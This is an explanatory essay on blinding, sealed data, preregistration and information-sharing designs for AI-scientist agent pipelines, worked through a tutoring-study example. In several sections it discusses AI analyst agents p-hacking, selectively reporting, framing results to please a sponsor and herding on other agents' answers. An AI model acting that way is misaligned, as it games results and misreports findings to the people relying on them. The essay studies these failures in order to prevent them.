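# When hiding outcome information from AI agents improves collective reliability

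## What is hidden, from whom and until when

Blinding, also called masking, means keeping people involved in a study from knowing something that could bias their actions or judgments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised clinical trials, repeats the usual attribution of the idea to Benjamin Franklin. To test mesmerism, a fashionable eighteenth-century cure, Franklin blindfolded participants so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Medicine, particle physics, psychology and scholarly publishing have since developed their own ways of withholding information, which differ a good deal in what they hide, from whom and for how long.

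The same choices now arise for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan, run code and act on the results. An AI-scientist system consists of one or more such agents and carries out most steps of research, from the idea to the written paper. Its members, human or artificial, can usually see some outcome information, meaning anything that shows how a study or task is turning out, including results, scores, correct labels, and the answers and votes of other agents. Whether they should see it depends on how it affects collective reliability, which is how often the group's final conclusion is correct. A group can be unreliable even if all its members do careful work, for example when ten analysts each produce a result and somebody publishes only the luckiest one.

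### An example pipeline

Suppose a school authority wants to know whether a tutoring programme raises exam marks. It has records for 2,000 pupils, half of whom got their places by lottery. One agent, the proposer, suggests a hypothesis, such as that tutoring raises maths marks. An AI analyst receives the data and the question, chooses and runs an analysis, and reports a conclusion. A writer turns the conclusion into a paper, a reviewer judges the paper, and a selector, who may be a person or another agent, decides what to publish.

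Real systems look much like this. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), has separate phases for ideas, experiments, writing and reviewing. It gets the results after each experiment so that it can take notes for later planning and the write-up. *ScientistTwo* (2026) assigns each phase to specialised agents and pairs a review agent with a rebuttal agent that runs extra experiments in response to criticism. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) list the division into distinct roles, usually including a critic, as one of a few recurring components. The last selector tends to be human. In the systems that *Position* (2026) surveys, people start the project and evaluate the output.

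### P-values and false positives

Say the tutored pupils score three marks higher on average. The lottery may have happened to pick stronger pupils for tutoring. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if tutoring had no effect. You can picture this by shuffling the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" among the 2,000 pupils thousands of times and counting how often the gap is at least as big as the real one. Many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

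People often read the p-value as the probability that the result occurred by chance, or that there is no effect. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* calls both readings disastrously wrong. The calculation assumes that there is no effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true.

The false positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none, which is called a Type I error. For a single planned test with a threshold of 0.05, it is 5%. But the rate depends on the whole procedure, including everything the analyst tried and did not mention. If tutoring does nothing, and the analyst runs twenty independent analyses and reports whichever one comes out significant, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, though it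 could still be many times 5%.) Checking the data as they arrive and stopping once the p-value falls below the threshold also raises the false positive rate. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this practice, known as optional stopping.

Even when a procedure's false-positive rate is actually 5%, many of the published findings can be wrong. If the proposer produces 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them are true, and the test detects 80% of true effects, the analyst will find 80 real effects and 45 spurious ones (5% of 900). More than a third of the positive findings are then wrong. This matters for agents because they can propose and test hypotheses with so little effort.

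### Failures that hiding might prevent

The analyst in the example can defensibly count mathematics marks or all marks, keep or drop pupils who missed lessons, and adjust for earlier grades or not. If it sees the result of each version before choosing one, it can end up choosing an analysis by its result. Trying several analyses and reporting one because it is significant is called p-hacking. This can happen without dishonesty, since each choice can look sensible on its own. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) finds counterparts of optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting in experiments that use AI agents as participants. The equivalent in machine learning is to score many candidate methods on the test data and report the best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) considers this risk greater in AI-scientist systems because they get through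 candidates so fast.

A paper can report every number correctly and still mislead through motivated framing, which means describing or interpreting results so that they favour a conclusion someone wants. For example, tutoring might raise marks by one point with a p-value of 0.20, and the writer, knowing that the authority has already paid for the programme, might call this a promising trend. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, list motives including supporting one's own theory, refuting a competitor, being first, and avoiding an odd-looking result. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* also links motivated reasoning to p-hacking, in which scientists repeat analyses until one gives the desired answer.

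To frame a result in a way that pleases someone, a writer needs to know both what the data show and what that person hopes they show, so withholding either should prevent it. P-hacking is harder to prevent this way, because an analyst who doesn't know what the school authority wants still knows that significant results get published.

The remaining failure is herding, in which agents in a group follow the visible choices of others instead of their own evidence. For example, three analysts might work on the tutoring data in turn, each able to read the earlier reports. The first makes a coding error and reports an effect. The second has weak evidence against the effect but defers to the first, and the third follows because two colleagues already agree. The selector then counts three votes for the effect, all based on the first analyst's evidence.

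Hiding the analysts' answers from one another stops the copying, but it cannot make the answers independent. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose new hypotheses extending published papers, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being identical. For materials science papers, answers from different providers scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model; for biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Drawing ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science. The experiment measured similar ideas rather than shared mistakes, but it gives a reason to doubt that several models working separately provide as many independent opinions.

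### What each member could go without

The table sets out what each role could be denied in the tutoring example.

| Role | Could be denied | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Results from the data that will test the hypothesis | The hypothesis is on record |
| Analyst | The hoped-for result, group labels, correct answers, test scores, the programme's name, other analysts' answers | The analysis is final, or for good |
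| Writer | Which group had tutoring, what the authority hopes for | A text exists for either outcome |
| Reviewer | Authors' names, results, other reviewers' reports | Its own report is in |
| Selector | Results, scores, authors' names | The decision, or the rule for making it, is on record |

The programme's name is on the list because a language model may have read about the programme in training, and the name alone could then lead it to recall a published answer. The verdict rule in the last row sets out in advance which results count as support for the hypothesis. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives a version for groups, advising that when several teams analyse the same data, the collaboration should decide how to present its result before anyone looks at the separate numbers.

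Existing research practices cover most of the table, each in a different place.

**Blinding in clinical trials** hides which treatment each patient received. It can apply to patients, carers, data collectors, those who judge outcomes or those who analyse them, and each group can bias the results in a different way. According to the CONSORT guideline, data collectors who know the treatment may repeat a measurement that looks abnormal, while analysts may pick a favourable time point or drop patients whose results are inconvenient. The common label "double blind" doesn't make clear who was blinded. The guideline cites a survey of 200 trials described this way, whose authors reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups. Blinding also differs from allocation concealment, which hides the upcoming treatment from whoever enrols patients and ends once the patient has been assigned.

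Trials can extend blinding to the people who draw conclusions. The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, a study of brain-oxygen monitoring in extremely preterm infants, has two statisticians analyse the data separately, with the groups marked only A and B. The team then writes two abstracts, one assuming that A is the monitored group and one assuming that B is.

In physics, **blind analysis** hides the answer from the people measuring it until they have fixed their method. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes searches for rare particle decays in which researchers don't look at data from the region where the signal would appear until the selection rules and background estimates are final. For a precision measurement, software can add a secret constant to the value and remove it at the end. Someone other than the analyst has to hold the secret, so Bayesian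 Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* calls for at least two parties, a data manager and an analyst.

**Preregistration** means fixing and time-stamping the hypothesis and the analysis before the results can be seen. It keeps results from influencing the planner only if the planner has not seen them, which a time stamp cannot prove. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a six-level scale of researchers' access to the data. At level 6 the data do not yet exist; at level 5 a gatekeeper holds them; at level 4 the researchers could access them but certify that they have not; at level 3 they have received the data but certify that they have not looked; and by level 1 they have seen the key variables but not yet run the planned analyses. The scale also applies well to agents. An unread data file in the analyst's working folder is level 3, and keeping it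 out of the analyst's reach from the start would make it level 5.

In **results-blind review**, reviewers and editors don't see a study's results until they have decided whether to publish it. In the best-known form, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and commits to publishing whatever the researchers find, if they follow the agreed plan.

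**Masked peer review** hides names but not results. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for publishers, distinguishes single anonymized review, which hides the reviewers' identities from the authors; double anonymized review, which also hides the authors' identities from the reviewers; and triple anonymized review, which also hides both from the editor who decides. The standard treats separately whether reviewers can read one another's reports before making a recommendation, which is the part relevant to herding.

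**Sealed data** are withheld during the search for a method or finding and used only for the final test or choice. In machine learning they are called a holdout set. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) describes a scheme in which a third party splits the dataset at random, gives the researchers one part, and keeps the other until a journal has accepted the paper. The researchers then run the same analysis on the sealed part and publish those results.

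### For good, or until a judgement is on record

Nearly all of these practices hide information only temporarily. Physicists remove the secret constant, trial statisticians learn which group was A, and a journal may name its reviewers on publication. The general form is staged disclosure, which means showing information only after the person or agent has recorded a judgement made without it. They may then revise the judgement, but anyone can compare the two versions to see what effect the information had.

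Staged disclosure protects only the judgement already on record. If the analyst learns that its method failed on the sealed pupils, adjusts the method and asks for another try, the second method depends on the data meant to test it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a holdout set gives a valid estimate of accuracy because the method was chosen independently of it, and that each round of feedback reduces that independence.

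Permanently hiding the outcome from the analyst avoids the problem. A separate program could run the analyst's method on the sealed pupils and pass the outcome only to the selector. With AI agents, unlike people, an operator can also start a fresh copy that has no record of the earlier result. That helps much less than it seems to if somebody then picks among the copies by their scores.

### What hiding costs

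The most obvious drawback of hiding results is that errors can be missed. Suppose the school records use 999 to mark an absent pupil, and the analyst averages those entries in with the rest. Anyone who sees a mean mark of 140 out of 100 will spot the mistake, but a reviewer who sees only the methods may not. The neutrino paper gives the hypothetical example of a dark matter search in which every candidate event occurs at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month, which physicists would discover only after unblinding. Physicists have an unwritten rule against changing an analysis after unblinding, but they therefore allow an exception when leaving it unchanged would look stupid. They can also unblind a small part of the data early to guard against surprises.

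That precaution uses up data. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that a team can call its analysis fully blind only if the final result excludes the events used to tune the method. Splitting a dataset likewise leaves fewer cases for both the search and the test. In simulations by Fafchamps and Labonne, which correct for testing many hypotheses, the split design reliably detected a fairly small effect of 0.2 standard deviations once the sample passed 3,000, which is more than the tutoring study has. For an effect half that size, it needed 10,000 or more. The loss need not be large, however. *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* reports an improved split that keeps 90% of the rejections an optimal preregistered plan would achieve when the hypotheses are all equally plausible and interesting.

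Hiding outcomes also slows learning. A plan written before anyone has seen the data can include only hypotheses people have already thought of. Fafchamps and Labonne worry that this delays discovery, and their split of the data is meant to let researchers explore one part freely. How much an agent loses depends on how well it would have used the results. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces. Agents that ignore evidence lose less when results are hidden, but they are also poor analysts.

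Finally, harm may be discovered late. If tutoring were lowering the marks of the weakest pupils, interim results could reveal it in the first term, but only to someone with permission to look. For individual cases, clinical trials allow emergency unblinding, in which a doctor who needs to know one patient's treatment can find out. The CONSORT guideline warns that if every patient in a group carries the same code, such as A, disclosing one patient's treatment can disclose everyone's, so a separate code for each patient is safer.

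## Theory on when less information gives a more reliable result

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that makes hiding information look pointless. It compares sources of information about an unknown fact. One source is less informative than another if you could produce it from the other by adding noise or throwing something away, without knowing the fact itself. A results file with the scores deleted is less informative than the complete file, since anyone who has the complete file can delete the scores. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formal statement: every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with the more informative source, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose. (A Bayesian decision maker updates beliefs by the laws of probability and then picks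 the action with the best expected result.)

Someone with the complete file can always ignore the scores, so having them can't make the expected outcome worse.

But this theorem applies to a single person who reasons correctly, chooses freely and acts on their own behalf. Hiding information can help only when at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. This is often the case in a research group, because analysts use the same data to choose and test hypotheses, and members want different conclusions and copy one another.

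### Readers who misuse evidence

A simpler failure, which comes before any of these, is that the person reading the evidence may misinterpret it. Suppose the school authority in the tutoring example gains 20 by adopting a programme that works, loses 30 by adopting one that doesn't, and gets 0 if it does nothing. It should adopt only if it is more than 60% sure that the programme works. It starts out 50% sure, and a mildly encouraging pilot study should raise that to about 56%. An authority that reasons correctly still does nothing. An authority that overreacts and becomes 62.5% sure will adopt the programme and lose about 1.9 on average, so it would have been better off without the pilot. The payoffs and beliefs are from a worked example in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023).

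Underreaction does less damage. An authority that moves only part of the way towards the correct belief is never worse off with some information than with none, but more detailed information can still leave it worse off. Suppose it always moves halfway. A study that should leave it either 0% or 75% sure leads it to the right decision each time and earns it 5 on average. Now suppose a more detailed study divides the 75% cases into some that deserve 62.5% and some that deserve 87.5%. The authority wrongly holds back in the 62.5% cases, and its average falls to 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that systematically distort the correct belief, only Bayes' law both makes use of extra information and guarantees that it never hurts.

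Research groups also commit to fixed rules, such as reporting an effect whenever the p-value is below 0.05. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when the experimenter can't change the rule applied to the data. It splits the expected loss into the loss an ideal user of the same data would have and the extra loss from using the rule instead. More informative data can only reduce the ideal user's loss, but they can increase the extra loss by more than that reduction.

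They also show that more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief that the data would justify, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never rises above the curve. This result assumes that there are finitely many possible states of the world and that the rule depends on the data only through the justified belief. The overreacting authority fails the condition because its loss is zero until the belief reaches its trigger for adopting, then jumps up, and falls again only as adoption becomes the right choice. Evidence that moves the belief just past the trigger therefore does harm.

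In such cases, correcting the reader or replacing the rule, where possible, is better than hiding the information because it also preserves the benefit of having it.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

The usual 0.05 threshold assumes that the analyst chose the test without looking at its result. Reporting the best of twenty independent tests breaks that assumption and raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 64%. An ideal reader who saw all twenty results and knew how the analyst picked one could correct for this, but readers usually see only the reported result.

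Sealing half the data solves the problem even if nobody knows how many tests the analyst tried. The analyst searches the records of 1,000 pupils, with no limit on time, and chooses one hypothesis. A separate program then tests that hypothesis once on the other 1,000. If none of the effects exist, the sealed test gives a false positive 5% of the time, whether the analyst tried 20 hypotheses or 20,000.

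Testing on only half the pupils reduces statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. A test on all 2,000 pupils has 80% power if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With half the pupils, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the same effect is only 1.98 standard errors. That is barely above the 1.96 needed for significance, so power falls to about 51%.

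Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the analyst picked the right hypothesis. Suppose only one of the twenty effects is real, and the analyst picks whichever looks strongest in the open half. That will be the real one about 44% of the time, so the whole procedure finds the effect a little over a fifth of the time. An analyst who could list all twenty tests in advance would do better to use every pupil and divide the threshold by twenty, to 0.0025. That would find the effect about 41% of the time, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. So the case for sealed data is strongest when the tests can't be listed in advance, as when an agent keeps inventing new analyses in response to what it finds.

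### How much peeking matters

Looking at data does not always cause the same amount of bias. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that applies to any way of exploring them. Their analyst could report any of m estimates, written φ₁ to φₘ, whose true values are μ₁ to μₘ. After seeing the data, the analyst chooses which one to report, and T stands for that choice. The bias is the average gap between the reported estimate and its true value, and it satisfies

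|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; φ)).

Here σ measures the noise in each estimate. The result requires the errors to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, or how much you could learn about the analyst's choice of analysis from the values of all the estimates. If the analyst chose in advance or used separate data to choose, both the mutual information and the bias are zero.

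Suppose an analyst has twenty independent estimates of effects that are all zero, each with a standard error of one mark, and reports the largest. The mutual information is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, which gives a bound on the bias of 2.4 marks. The largest estimate is 1.9 marks on average, so a useless programme would seem to raise marks by nearly two. With 1,000 estimates, the bound is 3.7 marks and the average is 3.2, so running fifty times as many analyses less than doubles the bias.

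An analyst can see much of the data without learning anything about the noise in the estimates, which is the information that can cause bias. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who measures many biological markers, keeps the one that varies most, and then estimates its average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so choosing the marker this way causes no bias, even though the choice depended entirely on the data. This suggests a way to hide outcomes while still letting the analyst catch errors in the data. An analyst who sees the pupils' marks without the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" can spot that somebody coded absences as 999, but will learn next to nothing about the gap between the groups.

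Bias also depends on how strong the real effects are. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, only one of which was of a real effect, and increased that effect from one to four standard errors. As the effect grew, its estimate was more consistently the highest, so chance had less influence on which estimate was selected and the bias shrank. Hiding results from the analyst therefore helps most when the real effect is small enough for noise to determine which estimate is highest.

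The bound applies to the average error over many repetitions, so the error in a single report can be much larger. Nobody knows the mutual information for a real analyst, but you can cap it by restricting what the analyst sees.

### Answering a few questions about sealed data

A sealed dataset can release a little information without making the final test unreliable. Suppose an agent may ask five times whether its latest method beats the previous one, and the program holding the data answers only "yes" or "no". There are then 32 possible strings of answers. If the agent otherwise behaves predictably, it can end up with at most 32 different final analyses, so a threshold of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, keeps the false positive rate at 5%. If the program instead gave p-values to three decimal places, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible strings, too many for this kind of correction to be useful.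 *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) credits Dwork and colleagues with guarantees based on the length of the output.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, uses sealed data more sparingly. The analyst has open data, and only a program can read the sealed data. When the analyst asks about a quantity, such as the accuracy of a prediction method, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two values roughly agree, the program returns the open-data value, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the method has probably fitted noise in the open data, and the program returns the sealed value with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times. The program also adds noise to the comparison itself, so that the analyst can't find the sealed value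 by asking many nearly identical questions. An analyst whose methods rarely fit noise can ask a very large number of questions before reaching the limit.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) concludes from this research that the less information the earlier stages of an analysis reveal, the less bias the later stages can add. Both schemes follow this principle.

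Answers can also be limited without adding noise. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023), each answer depends on a small random subset of the records and can take only a few values. The extra bias stays small as long as the number of questions, times the number of possible answers to each, is no more than about n/w, where n is the number of records and w is the subset size. With 2,000 sealed pupil records, ten records per question and yes-or-no answers, that allows around 100 questions. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens gradually and becomes worthless at around 20,000 questions.

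Limiting answers can also make them less useful. Russo and Zou simulated a search through 101,000 estimates, of which 1,000 were of real effects, and compared reporting the top 100 with a partly random choice that favoured high values. When the effects were strong, both methods picked almost entirely real effects, and the partly random choice had much less bias. When the effects were moderate, it still had less bias but picked fewer real effects. When the effects were weak, both methods did badly.

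Noise can also separate good analysts from bad ones. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) models a dataset owner who publishes a noisy version of the data and a policymaker who tests each proposed cause on the original. Some analysts understand the subject, while others know nothing about it and just search for correlations. The noise creates false correlations for the second group to find, and these tend to fail on the original data. Too much noise would presumably hamper the knowledgeable analysts too.

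### When members want different things

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the decision maker knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) gives an example where this assumption fails. A receiver relies on a sender who knows the truth but has its own aims. If μ is the receiver's initial belief that some claim is true, its expected payoff is 2 − 3μ when μ is below one half and 2μ otherwise. A receiver who starts at exactly one half can therefore expect 1. If it first gets a hint that moves its belief to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, its expected payoff becomes 0.65 or 1.1, which averages about 0.88. The partial information in this hint harms the receiver, although learning the whole truth beforehand would raise its expected payoff to 2.

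#### Blind evaluation

*Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) applies this kind of reasoning to reviewers. In the model, an evaluator decides whether she will know the submitter's ability before she forms a subjective impression of the project's quality. She can't commit in advance to a standard for accepting projects.

Suppose a reviewer's impression of a paper is right 80% of the time. A famous laboratory's papers are good 90% of the time and an unknown laboratory's 10% of the time, and each submits half the papers. A reviewer who sees the names will accept the famous laboratory's paper even after a bad impression, because it is still 69% likely to be good. She will reject the unknown laboratory's paper even after a good impression, because it is only 31% likely to be good. She is right 90% of the time. Without the names, she can only follow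 her impression, and she is right 80% of the time. Hiding the names doubles her error rate from 10% to 20%, as Blackwell's theorem would lead you to expect.

However, the calculation treats the quality of the papers as given. When names are visible, neither laboratory gains by working harder, because the reviewer's impression never changes the decision, whereas it always does when names are hidden. In Taylor and Yildirim's model, informed review sets a standard that is too lenient for high-ability people and too strict for low-ability people, while blind review often gives better incentives but discards useful information.

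The evaluator prefers blind review when most candidates are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when her impression of quality is precise. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, explains the first and third conditions. When most candidates are able, motivating effort matters more than sorting them by ability. When the evaluator can judge the work accurately, knowing who did it adds little. In the opposite circumstances, she does better knowing who did the work.

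Droege considers an evaluator who knows they are prejudiced against women auditioning for an orchestra. If the prejudice is strong enough, the evaluator prefers a blind audition because it gives only able musicians a reason to prepare well. This result can fail if effort doesn't reliably produce a good performance. If the prejudice is mild and the candidate pool is able, a blind audition tends to attract weaker candidates instead.

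How far these results apply to AI-scientist systems depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator cannot commit to a standard. A group could often fix an AI reviewer's acceptance rule in advance, and a reviewer with the ideal rule could safely use authors' names. The second is that authors respond to incentives. An AI writer that gains nothing from acceptance has no reason to put in less effort when its reputation is good, though it might learn to if its developers train it on reviewers' verdicts. Even if either assumption fails, the reviewer may still overreact to a name by giving it too much weight.

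#### Pre-analysis plans

A pre-analysis plan is a detailed preregistration of the tests an analyst will run. A lone researcher with consistent aims doesn't need one because, as Kasy and Spiess (2024) point out in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, single decision makers have no reason to cheat themselves. But some criteria for choosing statistical rules lack this consistency, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a rule that was best before the data arrived is still best afterwards.

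Kasy and Spiess model an analyst who wants a particular decision and a decision maker who wants the right one. In their example, a treatment is tested at up to two sites. The experiment yields a result with probability 90% at site 1 and 50% at site 2. Each result equals the true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Only the analyst knows which experiments yielded results, so the analyst can leave out a disappointing one and let the decision maker assume that the experiment never happened.

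The table compares four rules the decision maker could use. The rates follow from the example's assumptions, with a one-sided test at 5% and an analyst who reports whatever helps most.

| Decision maker's rule | False positive rate | Chance of detecting a true effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 56% |
| Insist on results from both sites | 2.3% | 31% |
| Consider only site 1 | 4.5% | 40% |
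| Test the sites that the analyst named in advance | 4.8% | 53% |

Naming the sites beforehand detects almost as many real effects as blind trust does, without the excess false positives. That excess grows with the number of sites. Kasy and Spiess find that with ten sites and no real effect, the trusting rule still reports one about half the time.

They also show that a plan of this sort is the best the decision maker can do in general. The analyst picks any valid test before seeing any data. If a result the test needs is later missing, the decision maker assumes the worst about it. The analyst can therefore use its expertise to choose the test but can't change the test after seeing the data. If the analyst sends no message before the data arrive, the decision maker can't use that expertise at all.

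The argument applies only when the analyst has private information and its aims conflict with the decision maker's. If the two want the same thing, the analyst can explain its choices after seeing the data and nothing is lost. The model also assumes that the analyst can withhold results but cannot invent them, and that the decision maker can't tell which results exist. Kasy and Spiess note that without that uncertainty, the decision maker could demand every result. The uncertainty seems to me the assumption most worth questioning for AI analysts, since an operator can keep a complete log of what an agent ran.

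 In a system with such a log, somebody who reads all of it could do much of the work of a plan.

The model leaves out the burdens of planning, such as the effort of writing a plan. It also leaves out reviewers who ask for extra results and analysts who have a reputation to protect. A plan does not have to be elaborate, though. Kasy and Spiess worked through a case based on an experiment with payment schemes for a typing task. When the analyst knew which results would be available, the best possible plan had average power of 52%, compared with 50% for a simple standard test. When the analyst was unsure, the figures were 32% and 26%.

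*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) models the researcher's costs instead. It compares an experiment with a pre-analysis plan to an observational study whose author could manipulate the data, and finds the experiment preferable if the observational study is cheap enough to carry out. AI analysts make observational studies very cheap.

### Copying in groups

Members of a group can mislead one another even if they all want the truth and reason perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed this with a model of an informational cascade. Agents take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier agents' choices but not their signals.

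The first agent follows its signal. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it flips a coin. If the first two choices match, together they outweigh any single signal, so the third agent copies them whatever its own signal is. The fourth agent learns nothing new from the third's choice, so it is in the same position and copies too, as does every later agent. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

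The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. They are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%, and in the remaining 21% of cases the process restarts. The sequence therefore settles on the right answer with probability 59.5/79, or about 75%, however many agents join it. If eleven agents instead answered without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be right about 92% of the time. With only three such agents, the majority would be right 78% of the time, still more often than the sequence.

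This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because seeing the earlier choices still helps the agent that sees them. The third agent is right about 74% of the time if it looks at those choices and 70% if it doesn't. Later agents and whoever counts the votes are worse off, because a copied choice contains no new evidence. To avoid this loss, the group only needs to hide choices until every agent has recorded one.

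Sharing more information would also prevent cascades. If each agent passed on its signal as well as its choice, the eleventh agent would know everything the eleven independent voters knew, and would be right as often as their majority. Cascades depend on agents seeing conclusions without the evidence behind them. Agents could also avoid cascades by reporting exactly how confident they were, provided others could trust those reports.

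The advantage of the independent majority is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes the theorem as showing that majority voting becomes more accurate as the group grows if the opinions are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. Eleven independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time, so hiding answers does not make the majority reliable on a question that most agents get wrong.

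Real agents are seldom fully independent. If every pair of n voters has the same correlation ρ, their average vote varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With no correlation, eleven voters count as eleven. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as 3.7, and with 0.5 as 1.8. Adding voters soon stops helping, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A hundred voters with a correlation of 0.2 count as 4.8. Hiding answers lowers ρ only to the extent that it comes from copying.

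The formula describes how much the average vote varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose eleven agents are each right 70% of the time. On one question in five they all repeat the same source, which is also right 70% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently. The correlation is 0.2, yet the majority is right 88% of the time. Three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would reach 78%, and five would reach 84%. The effective number is therefore useful as a warning, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the group's accuracy.

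### Sharing evidence in networks

In a cascade, the harm comes from sharing choices, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that sharing evidence can also make a group less reliable. He adapted a model in which scientists choose repeatedly between two actions, such as two treatments. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes a version in which everybody knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment they currently believe is better and shares the results with their neighbours in a network. All of them then update their beliefs.

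Scientists who give up on B stop producing evidence about it, so if everyone gives up, the group never finds out that B was better. In a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, an early run of bad luck with B can discourage the whole group at once. In a ring, where each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and some are still testing B when better results come in. Zollman found that the ring reached the truth more often than the complete network, but took longer.

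Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring is more reliable only in a narrow part of that range, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the samples are small and the treatments barely differ. Elsewhere, the complete network is about as reliable as the ring, and it is faster.

Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If B succeeds 51% of the time, a trial with 100 patients will show a success rate below one half about 38% of the time, which is often enough to mislead a well-connected group. The figure falls to about 2% if B succeeds 60% of the time, or if B succeeds 51% of the time but the trial has 10,000 patients. Misleading results are then rare, so restricting communication only causes delay. An AI-scientist system that can easily run large experiments will often be in this position, but one that compares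 nearly equal methods on a small test set will not.

The group could also keep everyone in contact and require a few members to continue testing B. This would directly address the problem in the model, which is that evidence about B stops coming in.

Weatherall and O'Connor change the model so that scientists also like to do what their neighbours do. A scientist adds a bonus k to an action's expected success for each neighbour who chose it in the last round, and subtracts k for each who didn't. If a scientist has five neighbours who all use A, and k is only 0.01, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.05. A scientist who believes that B succeeds five percentage points more often will therefore still use A, and will produce no evidence about B. Conformity generally made it harder for the simulated communities to reach the truth, and some communities split permanently into opposing camps. Zollman argued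 in 2010 that conformity can help, but in his model each agent starts with independent private information, and following the majority combines that information.

Distrust can have a similar effect. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, scientists share their evidence honestly but give less weight to results from people whose beliefs are far from their own. Communities can then polarise, and their beliefs usually become less accurate. Scientists who could see one another's data but not one another's beliefs would have no basis for this discounting.

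Hiding opinions can also prolong an error. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates sixteen agents choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory implies that substances lose mass when they burn, and the oxygen theory implies that they gain it. Eight agents observe the change in mass, which is the decisive evidence. The other eight observe only how much gas the substance absorbs, which both theories can explain. All sixteen share their predictions under each theory.

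When the agents kept their preferences between the theories private, those who observed gas came to favour phlogiston. When they shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen, though sharing hardly affected those who observed mass. Sharing helped because it gave half the group evidence they could not otherwise get, and because the agents reported how strongly they supported each theory instead of only which one they preferred.

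## Comparisons of clinical trials with and without blinding

Medical researchers have often tested similar treatments both with and without blinding, so there is a large body of evidence on blinding itself. Some reviews compare blinded and unblinded judgements within the same trial, while others compare whole trials, and their results conflict.

Blinded trials usually hide the treatment but not the outcome, since an assessor has to look at a wound, for example, to decide whether it has healed. Hiding who received which treatment also hides which treatment is doing better, usually until the data are final, although a monitoring committee may see results earlier. Comparisons of blinded and unblinded trials are indirect evidence about groups of AI agents, and they apply best to agents that grade other agents' work.

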